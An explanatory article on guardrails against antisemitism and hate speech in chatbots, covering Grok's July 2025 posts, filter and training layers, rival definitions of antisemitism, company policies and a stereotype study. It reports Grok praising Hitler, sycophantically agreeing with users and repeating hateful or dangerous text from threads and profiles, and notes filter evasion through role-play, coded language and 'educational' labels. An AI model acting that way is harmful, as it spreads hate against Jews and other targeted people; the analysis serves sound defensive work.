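# Guardrails against antisemitism and hate speech in generative chatbots

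## How a chatbot comes to produce hateful text, and where it can be stopped

Guardrails are measures in training, instructions or filters that a developer uses to try to keep a chatbot's replies within a policy. The guardrails on Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed on July 8, 2025, when the chatbot posted insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and praised Adolf Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes the posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI stopped the bot's replies that evening and apologised later in the week for an update that had been live for 16 hours.

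Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people for a protected trait such as religion, ethnicity or sexuality, though laws and company policies differ on its exact limits. Antisemitism often contains no open insult and relies instead on tropes, which are recurring false stories or images about Jews, such as the claim that they secretly control banks or the media. It also uses coded language, meaning innocent-looking words, numbers or symbols that are hateful to those who know the code. A program that searches for slurs would miss one of Grok's phrases from that day, because it consisted of three everyday words. Czopek explains that they come from a meme about Jewish surnames.

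### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a certain bank collapsed. Several steps take place before an answer appears, and the developer can intervene at each one. Their order varies a little between products.

1. The program starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's messages. These can include rules about hate speech. They can also set a persona, the character and tone that the developer wants the chatbot to adopt. Small edits matter here: Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

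2. Next comes the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, describes the input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source: OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web search. If a chat in ChatGPT grows too long, the program cuts it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what has gone. A developer can also limit how long a conversation runs, or start a clean one after a hostile exchange.

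3. The program may add retrieved material, such as news pages about the bank or posts from a social network. The developer can choose which sources to admit and can train the model to treat their text as information only. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, with its own fixed rules at the top, and gives no authority at all to tool results or quoted text. A web page that contains an order to the model should therefore have no force as an order. Its claims and its wording still sit in front of the model.

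4. A filter can check the user's message before the model answers. A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that allows, blocks or flags a message. It typically gives the message a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. A hateful message that gets through is a miss, and a legitimate one that the filter blocks is a false alarm.

5. The model then generates the reply. The program has split all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The guardrail at this step is the model's training, which has made some continuations likelier than others. Some models first write out hidden reasoning, which gives them room to consider a rule before they answer.

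6. A second filter can read the finished reply and block or replace it before anyone sees it. After the July posts, xAI announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. The wording suggests a check at this point, added after the damage.

Once the reply is on the screen, only monitoring is left. The company can log the failure, delete the reply if it appeared somewhere the company controls, and fix whatever let it through.

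### Why a model can write antisemitic text at all

A language model learns by predicting the next token across a huge amount of human writing, much of it from the web. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the training tokens of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It cites an earlier study that found hate speech on 2–6% of the archive's pages, though that study examined only about 1% of the files. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) labelled 3 million pages from Common Crawl and two collections derived from it, and judged 2.1–4.1% of them toxic. That figure also covers sexual content, self-harm, crime and disinformation, so the share for hate alone is lower.

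Even if only 2% of web pages were toxic, a collection of a billion pages would hold 20 million toxic ones. To predict how an antisemitic pamphlet continues, a model has to learn the tropes that such pamphlets use, just as it learns the conventions of recipes. It can learn them without anyone intending it to. The same knowledge lets the model recognise a trope and explain where it came from.

That is one reason why developers cannot simply delete hateful text from the training data. A history of the Holocaust and a neo-Nazi site share much of their vocabulary. Mendu and colleagues therefore separate toxic pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which report or analyse it. They found the topical kind more common, at 3.4–10.6% of pages. The two are hard to tell apart. For hate and violence, their classifier, a set of instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.73, meaning that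 73% of the pages it flagged were toxic, and a recall of 0.61, meaning that it missed about four in ten toxic pages. These figures are rough because the test set held only 43 toxic pages of this kind. The researchers attribute the weak result to pages that only report somebody's hateful statement.

So developers mostly rely on a further round of training, in which they reward good replies and make hateful ones less likely, though not impossible. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) collected antisemitic and racist continuations from nine language models of that period, several of them small by today's standards. Newer models are much better trained, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still lists reasons why its models depart from its written rules. For instance, training cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use, and a model may give the right answers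 in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Training harder against hateful text can also produce over-refusal, where the model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, such as when a teacher asks for help with a lesson on Nazi propaganda.

The guardrail layers are, in full, the choice of training text, the training of the model, the system prompt, the control of what enters the conversation, the input filter, the output filter and the monitoring afterwards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes such combinations as "defence-in-depth", a strategy meant to limit the harm when one safeguard fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual illustration of this strategy, slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another. The strategy works only if the layers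 miss different things. For example, two filters trained on lists of slurs will both pass a hateful remark about surnames that contains no slur.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Altemir Marinas and colleagues conclude that the main defence for such models is to examine the training data.

### Four kinds of hateful output

It matters how the hate got into the reply, because different guardrails are in a position to catch it.

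A chatbot may produce hateful text that the user didn't ask for. For example, a user might ask why a bank failed, and the chatbot might blame the owners' Jewish ancestry. The question is innocent, so a filter on incoming messages won't catch the problem, and stopping it depends on the training, the system prompt and the check on the finished reply. Grok did something similar in May 2025, when it answered a question about a baseball pitcher's pay with a passage on "white genocide" in South Africa. Czopek reports that xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

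Agreement differs in that the user supplies the hateful claim. For example, someone writes that Jews caused the financial crisis and asks the chatbot to confirm it, and it does. This happens because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or imitate the user. In July 2025 a user asked Grok which historical figure would best deal with a supposed problem of "anti-white" hatred, and Grok picked Hitler. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". It would be better for a chatbot to refuse or to reply with counter-speech, which explains why the claim is false or harmful.

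A chatbot may also write hateful material on request, such as a leaflet, a joke or a set of taunts. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a flatmate advertisement that excludes people of one race. The model should write the advertisement and leave out the exclusion. Plain requests are the easiest for an input filter to spot, but users can disguise them by asking the chatbot to play a role. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, a collection of 182,707 public conversations involving Grok, found that toxic replies clustered where users had told the bot to play a character or where it had copied a user's hostile tone. In both cases, the model followed the style as it would any other instruction.

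Finally, a chatbot may repeat hate without comment. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an article that accuses Jews of running the press, and the chatbot might present the accusation as fact. This can happen to people who weren't trying to provoke anything. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, included document summaries among the five types of interaction in its AI Index, a test meant to reflect average users rather than bad actors.

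The correct behaviour is less obvious here than in the other cases. OpenAI allows a model to quote a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if the model labels the line as propaganda and explains the harm, but counts the same quotation as a violation if the model adds only that the slogan was common at the time. OpenAI also tells the model to translate, paraphrase or summarise sensitive text that the user has supplied, because the user already has it. A summary can follow both rules by attributing the claim ("the article alleges"). An output filter that checks only the words may still wrongly block that summary because it contains the accusation.

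### Private chats and bots that post in public

Most assistants on social platforms, including Meta's on Instagram, talk to one user at a time. On X, anyone can tag Grok in a discussion, and it replies publicly in the thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025. Nearly 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and the median response time was 2.68 minutes, which leaves little time for human review.

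Most replies reach few people; in the same data, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. The researchers classed 0.4% of prompts as harassment. The danger lies in the rare reply that spreads. Screenshots can preserve such a reply after it is removed, and Czopek could still quote Grok's July posts from images. A public reply also carries the company's name, and it can hurt people who never used the chatbot, such as the person whose surname it singles out.

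In a private chat, hostile text normally comes from the user, a document or a web search, but a chatbot replying in a public thread can also pick it up from any stranger who posted earlier. In a statement about the July incident quoted by Engadget, xAI said the update had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and had led it to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. A related weakness remained a year later, in August 2026, when users got Grok to publish a baseless accusation against Musk and a call for his killing, apparently by having it repeat text from their own profiles (IBTimes UK, August 2026). Neither post was hate speech, but antisemitic text in a profile could get into Grok's posts the same way.

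In repeated provocation, one user in a conversation or many users in public keep trying to get a hateful reply from the chatbot. Public threads also suit this tactic because everyone watching can see the wording of any attempt that succeeds.

Migliarini and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity classifier on Grok's replies from March to early October 2025, and it flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Most were obscenities or casual insults. The classifier put none under "identity attack", the category closest to hate speech, even though the period includes July 8. The researchers warn that moderators may have deleted the worst posts before data collection, so the true rate is probably higher. This kind of classifier may also miss insinuations that contain no abusive words. The 0.09% is therefore better treated as a minimum rate of crude language than as a measure of antisemitism.

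Even so, outsiders could make that count because the replies were public. Private chats are harder for outsiders to audit, or test systematically. Auditors can put their own questions to the model, but the company that made it holds the record of what the model told everyone else. A private conversation can also run for hours with no third person to object or report it.

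## Deciding what counts as antisemitism and hate speech

Before a developer can train a model against hate speech or set a filter to catch it, someone has to write down what the term covers. "No hate speech" is too vague a rule, because the model, the filter and human reviewers will interpret it differently. The model processes a whole conversation, a filter may get only a single message, and a reviewer judges the reply afterwards from the log. As a result, the filter may block an answer that the model's trainers had rewarded.

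For antisemitism, developers can start from one of three published definitions, which agree on most things and part ways over Israel.

### Three definitions and their critics

Governments mostly use IHRA's *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016). IHRA, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, is an intergovernmental body that deals with Holocaust education and remembrance. Its core sentence calls antisemitism "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". That settles few cases, so eleven examples do most of the work. Four of them don't mention Israel:

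- calling for or justifying the killing or harming of Jews
- making false, dehumanising or stereotypical claims about Jews, including the myth that they control the media, the economy or governments
- blaming Jews as a people for what one Jewish person or group did
- denying the Holocaust

The other seven do mention it:

- accusing Jews or Israel of inventing or exaggerating the Holocaust
- accusing Jewish citizens of being more loyal to Israel than to their own country
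- denying Jews the right to self-determination
- holding Israel to standards that nobody applies to other democracies
- using classic antisemitic images to describe Israel or Israelis
- comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis
- holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does

More than 40 countries have adopted or endorsed the IHRA working definition of antisemitism, including the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Israel. Supporters want police, schools and moderators to work from the same examples. According to the American Jewish Committee's *What is the IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism?*, the need for a definition arose in the early 2000s, when attacks on Jews in Europe no longer came only from the far right. IHRA credits the definition with helping organisations moderate online content, including by training AI tools.

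The main objection is that the Israel examples cover ordinary political speech. Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, traces the text to a 2004 draft led by an American pro-Israel group, and says the text was new in treating certain criticisms of Israel as antisemitic. Defenders can reply that the text exempts criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country" and makes every example depend on "the overall context". That reply is fair when a careful person applies the definition, but it helps much less when a developer copies the eleven examples into a filter's instructions without the caveats, or when the filter's input is a single sentence with no context.

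In March 2021, a group of scholars of the Holocaust, Jewish studies and the Middle East published an alternative to the IHRA definition, *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021). It had 210 signatories at first and has since gained more than 400. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", or against Jewish institutions as Jewish. Of its 15 guidelines, five are general, five describe speech about Israel and Palestine that is antisemitic on its face, and five describe speech that is not, such as support for boycotts. The signatories consider the IHRA text so unclear that it weakens the fight against antisemitism, and they want to protect open debate about the future of Israel and Palestine. In The Forward's *A new declaration aims to fight antisemitism without curtailing free speech*, one of the drafters added that the way people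 have used the IHRA definition makes it harder for Jews to form alliances with other victims of racism.

Critics think the declaration is too permissive. A column in The Algemeiner, *Yet Another Attempt to Sanitize Anti-Zionism*, accuses it of making anti-Zionism look acceptable. The signatories anticipated this objection and wrote that calling a view "not antisemitic" doesn't mean they endorse it. They also wrote that hostility to Israel can come from hatred of Jews, a reaction to human rights violations or a Palestinian's own experience. A developer can likewise classify a request as not antisemitic and still have the chatbot decline it for another reason, such as harassment.

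The third text comes from the Nexus Task Force, an American group that began at the University of Southern California and is now based at Bard College. *Nexus White Paper* (Back, Beller and colleagues, 2020) first set out the group's reasoning, arguing that speech about Israel should face the same test as any other speech about Jews. *The Nexus Document* (Nexus Project, 2021) followed as a guide for policymakers and community leaders, and the group updated it in 2024. Under this document, paying disproportionate attention to Israel is not in itself proof of antisemitism, since someone may care about Israel for personal reasons or because of American military aid, but treating Israel differently solely because it is a Jewish state is antisemitic.

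The Jerusalem Post's *New definitions of antisemitism diminish the role of Israel and Zionism* complained that the Nexus group seems untroubled by bigotry connected with Israel. This is hard to reconcile with the Nexus Document, because most of its nine points on what is antisemitic concern such bigotry. A better complaint would be that the Nexus tests depend on motives, which are easy to hide. One of the drafters defended the document's complexity in Jewish Journal's *Nuance is crucial in fighting hate*, arguing that simply equating anti-Zionism with antisemitism leaves no room for nuance. The same article reports that the White House, in its strategy against antisemitism, said the United States had "embraced" the IHRA definition and that it "welcomes and appreciates" the Nexus Document.

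### Three statements under the definitions

The claim that Jews control the banks is antisemitic under all three definitions. IHRA's example about Jewish power covers it, and the Jerusalem Declaration names Jewish ownership of the banks as one of the fantasies at the centre of classic antisemitism. The Nexus definition includes negative beliefs about Jews, and Back and colleagues treat the image of Jews as secretive and controlling as part of antisemitism. The Nexus Project's *Nexus Campus Guide* (2024) gives the general rule that using an antisemitic trope makes an expression antisemitic, and notes that words can be antisemitic even if the speaker doesn't mean harm.

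A chatbot should never assert that Jews control the banks, even to a user who seems merely curious. The claim is still antisemitic if "Jews" is replaced with "the Rothschilds", which the Jerusalem Declaration gives as an example of coded speech, or with "Israel". Reporting that a Jewish banker committed fraud is not antisemitic, but blaming Jews as a people for the fraud is.

The definitions diverge on the statement that Israel's existence is a racist endeavour. The IHRA definition uses almost these words as an example of denying Jewish self-determination, so the statement may be antisemitic under that definition, depending on the overall context. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, it is not antisemitic on its face. The declaration's guidelines protect opposition to Zionism as a form of nationalism, along with evidence-based criticism of Israel's "institutions and founding principles". Under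 the same guidelines, however, it is antisemitic to deny Jews in Israel the right to live there as equals.

Under the Nexus text, whether opposition to a Jewish state is antisemitic depends on the speaker's reasons. Someone who opposes every state founded on ethnic nationalism, or whose family lost its home when Israel was created, is not necessarily antisemitic. Back and colleagues also mention Jews who oppose a Jewish state on religious or ethical grounds. But someone who accepts national self-determination for every people except Jews is antisemitic under the Nexus text.

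Both sides of this dispute have a reasonable worry. People use "Zionist" as a substitute for "Jew", and a policy that exempts all talk of Zionism is easy for them to evade. But a policy that always treats the statement as hate speech would stop a chatbot from helping a student write up one side of a public scholarly debate. The choice of policy also affects test results, since ADL scores chatbots on anti-Zionist statements as well as older antisemitic ones.

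A developer can write a workable rule without settling the whole dispute. If a user asks whether the statement is antisemitic, the chatbot can explain the disagreement and say who holds each view. If a user asks for an essay defending the statement, the developer has to choose, and should write the choice down so that reviewers don't each make their own. If a user asks for a text that holds local Jews responsible for Israel's actions, the chatbot should decline, because all three definitions treat that as antisemitic.

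Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who shouts a Nazi slogan at a rally uses it, while a teacher who quotes it in a history lesson to explain the harm it did mentions it. IHRA and the Jerusalem Declaration both require attention to context, but none of the three definitions has a clause about quotation, so the policy needs its own rule for quoted material.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec permits a model to depict hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, provided the reply doesn't endorse or legitimise it. As the leaflet example in the previous section showed, naming the source and date isn't enough; the reply also has to explain the harm. Adding a disclaimer to propaganda doesn't make it a discussion of propaganda, either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the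 terrorist group ISIS, and the model condemns ISIS but then writes the pamphlet, which OpenAI counts as a violation. The model should instead explain how such pamphlets work, for instance by promising belonging, and how communities can counter them. By the same reasoning, a model could give a teacher a real slogan with an explanation, but not write new Nazi propaganda.

Judging a reply by whether it explains the slogan is safer than relying on who the user claims to be, because anyone can say they are a teacher. CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, reports that people attach "educational" labels to openly anti-Jewish posts to get them past filters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* (October 2026). A reviewer can assess the reply without knowing who asked for it.

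### From a definition to a rulebook

A developer who has picked a definition still has to turn it into something that different people and programs will apply in the same way. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) had to do this in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* because they wanted language models to label 125,718 posts from Facebook and Telegram. They chose the IHRA definition as their base. They argue that the Jerusalem Declaration is difficult to use at this scale because many of its distinctions depend on context and on the speaker's intent, which the text of a post usually doesn't reveal.

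They divided antisemitism into 26 categories and wrote a codebook, a manual for labelling. Each entry has a short definition, the category's distinguishing features, and examples that do and do not belong in it. They built the codebook over four rounds. In each round, a model proposed labels and a specialist in antisemitism research corrected a sample. Selected cases then went into the codebook as new examples. When they later refined the instructions to fix common mistakes, they mainly added more examples of what a category does not include.

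To test whether two people would reach the same answer, the specialist and a student of computational linguistics used a detailed manual to separately label 400 posts as antisemitic or not. They agreed on about 86% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was 0.715, which researchers usually call substantial. Agreement was lower on the finer categories. Only 16 of the 26 had a kappa above 0.4, partly because some had very few examples. Given this disagreement, a developer who expects a filter to be right 99% of the time on such material would first need to define what counts as right.

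Chatbot developers should have several people label the same replies before any training starts, and study the disagreements. Some come from carelessness. Others reveal a missing rule, such as whether a summary of an antisemitic article counts as antisemitic, and a new example can fix that. Adding a definition to a model's instructions doesn't replace this work, since Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, found that adding IHRA's examples didn't reliably improve the results.

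OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar form, with a short rule followed by example requests and replies that comply with it or violate it. Two of the requests are for flatmate advertisements and differ by about one word. In the one mentioned earlier, the user wants to exclude people by race, and the model must leave that out. In the other, the user wants to exclude parents, and the model should write the advertisement as asked, so a refusal counts as a violation. A trainer or reviewer can learn from the pair that the rule concerns protected traits, not exclusion in general.

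### Other lines a policy has to draw

Protected traits belong to people, not to states or ideologies, and it is legitimate to criticise a religion's doctrines but not to question its followers' right to live safely. OpenAI's model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, but it may offer to discuss concerns about the role of religion in public life. It should also write a paragraph against "conversion therapy", the attempt to change gay or trans people, because that criticises a practice without condemning a faith. The same distinction applies to Israel. Criticism of its army or government concerns a state, while a claim that Israelis are born cruel attacks people for their national origin. A general hate-speech rule can forbid that claim without anyone deciding whether it is also antisemitic.

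Jokes are harder to classify. OpenAI lets its model mock a short, balding computer science professor who asks to be mocked, but not write taunts for a user who bullies a schoolmate for being gay. The first case falls under a default ban on gratuitous abuse, which a user can switch off, and the second under a ban on hateful content, which nobody can switch off. Holocaust denial is still antisemitic when presented as a joke. CyberWell describes a video that disguised denial as an absurd calculation about baking pizzas, and both IHRA and the Jerusalem Declaration cover denial of the scale of the murders, with no exception for humour.

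Fiction needs its own rule, because a novel set in 1938 may need a character who talks like a Nazi. OpenAI's exception for hateful content covers "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts" and doesn't mention fiction, although its rule on erotica and gore allows for artistic contexts. Under a sensible reading, a chatbot could write a few hateful lines for the character in a scene that doesn't endorse them, but would refuse to write a three-page speech that would work as propaganda outside the story. Developers should state this rule in writing, with examples of both the short lines and the long speech.

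Some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them. Many gay and trans people, for example, now call themselves queer. Whether such a word is an insult depends largely on who says it, but a chatbot usually can't verify who the user is and doesn't belong to any of these groups itself. One practical policy is for the chatbot to let users apply the word to themselves without lecturing them, but not to introduce it on its own. OpenAI's rule on transforming text lets a model translate or correct the grammar of a poem that contains a reclaimed slur, as long as the model adds nothing disallowed. The user must supply the text of the poem, not just a title or link.

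A policy on coded language has to forbid meanings rather than words. CyberWell gives two examples. Some users post a juice-box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and some Arabic posts slightly alter letters and put dots between words to escape detection. The rule can forbid any expression that conveys a hateful claim about a protected group, and a separate list can record current codes and their innocent uses. Specialists need to revise that list often, since codes change once moderators learn them. Meaning can also depend on context. CyberWell found that filters missed praise for Hitler in comments under a news post because they evaluated each comment alone.

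### What the companies publish

Companies publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product, and the company can close the accounts of those who break it. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes what the model should write. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid harassment, threats and "hate-based violence" but have no separate entry for hate speech; the detailed ban is in the Model Spec.

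Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* address hate directly in their rules for users. Google announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had added possible exceptions, and 9to5Google quoted the clause.

| Company | Forbids | Allows | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Model Spec) | Slurs, insults and dehumanising language about protected groups; praise or help for violent extremism | Quotation with critical context; changes to text the user supplied; jokes about unprotected traits | How far hateful speech in fiction may go; which definition of antisemitism applies |
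| Anthropic | Promoting hateful behaviour; discrimination by protected trait; conspiracy stories that target a group; bullying and humiliation | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, as an exception to the ban on impersonation | What "hateful behavior" means; quotation in teaching |
| Google | Content that facilitates hatred or hate speech; harassment and bullying | Possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or for a substantial public benefit | How Google weighs the benefit against the harm |

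Anthropic's ban on conspiracy stories is particularly useful against antisemitism because it covers the claim that Jews control the banks even when the wording is polite, which a rule against insults might not. But the policy doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote such a story. Google's exceptions clause could allow it, but 9to5Google noted that the clause "doesn't get more specific than that", so users can't tell in advance whether an exception applies. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page explains that automated systems and human reviewers look for violations together, and they would need more detailed instructions than the public clause.

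xAI's site now carries its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars users from trying to generate content that is illegal where the relevant law applies. That clause gives different results in different places, because Holocaust denial is a crime in some countries and lawful in others. It can't supply a single worldwide standard for a bot that posts in public. The company's earlier consumer terms, xAI's *Terms of Service*, prohibited "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". "Harmful" could certainly include antisemitism, but the word alone gives a reviewer no way to decide about a joke or a quotation.

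The evidence on how Meta handles hateful content concerns Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, and may not describe the company's present rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model to avoid "hateful and harmful activities", a category that included discrimination alongside defamation, self-harm and eating disorders. These activities closely matched those prohibited by the model's licence. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample replies and the model is adjusted towards the kind they prefer. If these judges have only the word "discrimination" to go by, their own views about Israel, jokes and quotation will end up in the model.

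## Training the model to handle hateful requests

A written policy has no effect on a chatbot until the developer builds it into the training, which takes roughly four steps. The developer filters the text the model learns from, fine-tunes the model on example answers, trains it on comparisons between answers, and teaches it to apply the written rules itself. Companies combine the last two steps in different ways.

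### From raw text to example answers

Filtering can reduce the share of hateful pages in the training text, but Mendu and colleagues found that a classifier often confuses a hateful page with one that reports on hate. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of malicious behaviour in four open-weight models. They linked the internal features behind it to a collection of one million web documents, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A hate-speech filter would leave most such stories in place, and it should, because novels and history books are full of them. Filtering is still worthwhile against the crudest sources, such as neo-Nazi forums, but most of the protection has to come from the later steps.

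Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For a chatbot, these are sample requests with good replies, written by people or by another model. The model learns from them by predicting the next token, as it did in its original training. If the replies to hateful requests are polite refusals, it learns to refuse politely.

OpenAI's researchers keep "helpful-only" models for internal tests, which show how a model behaves without safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made one such version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the fine-tuning data, then rewarding the model for answering everything. That version scored 7% on a test of malicious or unethical answers because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, but it was not malicious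 in general. A model without safety training therefore doesn't necessarily volunteer hate, but it hasn't been trained to refuse requests for it.

Example answers are limited because they show the model only what to do. If every example that mentions Jews and a hostile claim ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever the two appear together, including when a teacher asks about Nazi propaganda. Developers can reduce this risk by pairing examples, such as a request for new propaganda and a request to explain an old poster.

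### Learning from comparisons

In preference training, judges see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Suppose a user asks whether Jews control the banks. Reply A says no, explains that the story is centuries old, and describes who owns and runs large banks. Reply B calls the subject sensitive, says opinions differ, and then lists some bankers with Jewish surnames. Reply B contains no slur, and a user who already believes the story may like it better, but a judge following the policy chooses A.

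Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives each reply a score, r. For each pair, training tries to make this loss small:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ turns any number d into a value between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−d). Here that value is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the judge prefers A. The logarithm is the natural one. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

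| State of the reward model | r(A) | r(B) | Difference | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the insinuating reply | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Sees no difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Favours the judge's choice | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each training step pushes A's score up relative to B's. The strength of this push is 1 − σ, which is 0.73 in the top row and 0.05 in the bottom row. The reward model therefore learns most from pairs it currently gets wrong.

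The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which applies nearly the same formula to the chatbot's own probabilities.

The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so if both are bad, the less bad one still wins and becomes more likely. The judge's choice is also the only information about hate in the calculation. If the judge doesn't recognise a list of surnames as an antisemitic insinuation, they may choose B, and the training will spread the mistake. A judge who always prefers the more agreeable reply will also make the model sycophantic.

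### Training against written rules

Collecting human judgements is slow, and a change of policy can make old ones useless. Developers therefore also train models directly on written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten replies. Next, a model compares pairs of replies using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human judgements in preference training.

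OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, applies to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI trains them on examples whose hidden reasoning refers to the relevant part of the safety policy, so that the model later recalls the policy without having it in the conversation. For example, if a user pastes a 1930s leaflet and asks for a translation, the model could recall the rule on user-supplied text and translate it. A different rule would apply if the user then asked for a modern version to hand out.

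Using a model to judge replies against written rules suits hate speech well, because the same words can be acceptable in one request and not in another. It also lets developers produce new training examples soon after changing a rule. But using a model doesn't make a vague rule clearer, and the model can miss coded language, as a person can. Developers should have specialists check a sample of the automated judgements, particularly those about insinuations.

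### Refuse, answer part of the request, or reply with counter-speech

All these methods need someone to decide which reply to reward. For example, a user might ask for a school newspaper article claiming that Jewish bankers planned the 2008 financial crisis. The chatbot could decline. It could also write an article about the real causes of the crisis and say that it has left out the accusation, or it could explain why the accusation is false and where such stories come from.

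Refusal is the most predictable way to handle a hateful request. It gives the user nothing to copy, and it is the right response when the request's whole purpose is harmful, such as writing a threat to send to a synagogue. But a curious student learns nothing from a refusal, and someone who believes a conspiracy theory may take it as confirmation.

Answering only the harmless part of a request helps users who have a legitimate purpose but include a hateful premise. The chatbot should say what it left out, or the user may not notice that the premise was the problem. This approach fails when the harmless part serves the harmful one. For example, a catchy layout helps someone who is distributing a racist leaflet.

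There is good evidence that counter-speech can change minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it tried to talk them out of it with facts. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and someone trying to provoke a chatbot in public may not be listening. A rebuttal also has to mention the claim, which other users can quote out of context, and a factual error in the rebuttal would help people promoting the claim. Someone who only wanted a summary may find a rebuttal preachy.

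In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved away from refusal as the standard response. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a form of training based on whether the reply is safe instead of whether the request looks malicious. The model can be rewarded for a partial answer, whereas earlier training pushed it to either help fully or refuse. OpenAI's rule for the flatmate advertisement follows the same idea. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats needless refusals and unrequested moralising as failures, and says the model should be open about what it is declining to do.

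A sensible default is for the chatbot to correct a hateful claim when a user asserts it or asks whether it's true, do the harmless part of a partly hateful request, and briefly decline a request with no harmless part.

### Stereotypes that remain after training

Preference training acts on what judges notice, so it can miss stereotypes in text that nobody would flag. *From Myth to Model* (2026), by the Israeli researchers Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman, looked for such stereotypes in *American Psychologist*, a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers used an indirect method because a chatbot asked for its opinion of Jews would have given the polite answer it was trained to give.

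Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produce 252 names of Americans aged 18 to 80. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that 126 were typically Jewish, such as Ethan Katz, and 126 were not, such as Tyler Johnson. The model then wrote a biography of about 100 words for each name, in the role of a novelist who chooses names to fit characters. It also had to give each character a home, a job, values, and three good and three bad traits, according to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026).

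The researchers removed the characters' names and all references to religion. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* describes how ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and 378 people then rated the characters on dozens of traits. Characters who originally had Jewish names were rated more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, and less likable and less community-minded. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* adds that the results held for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral, a French model.

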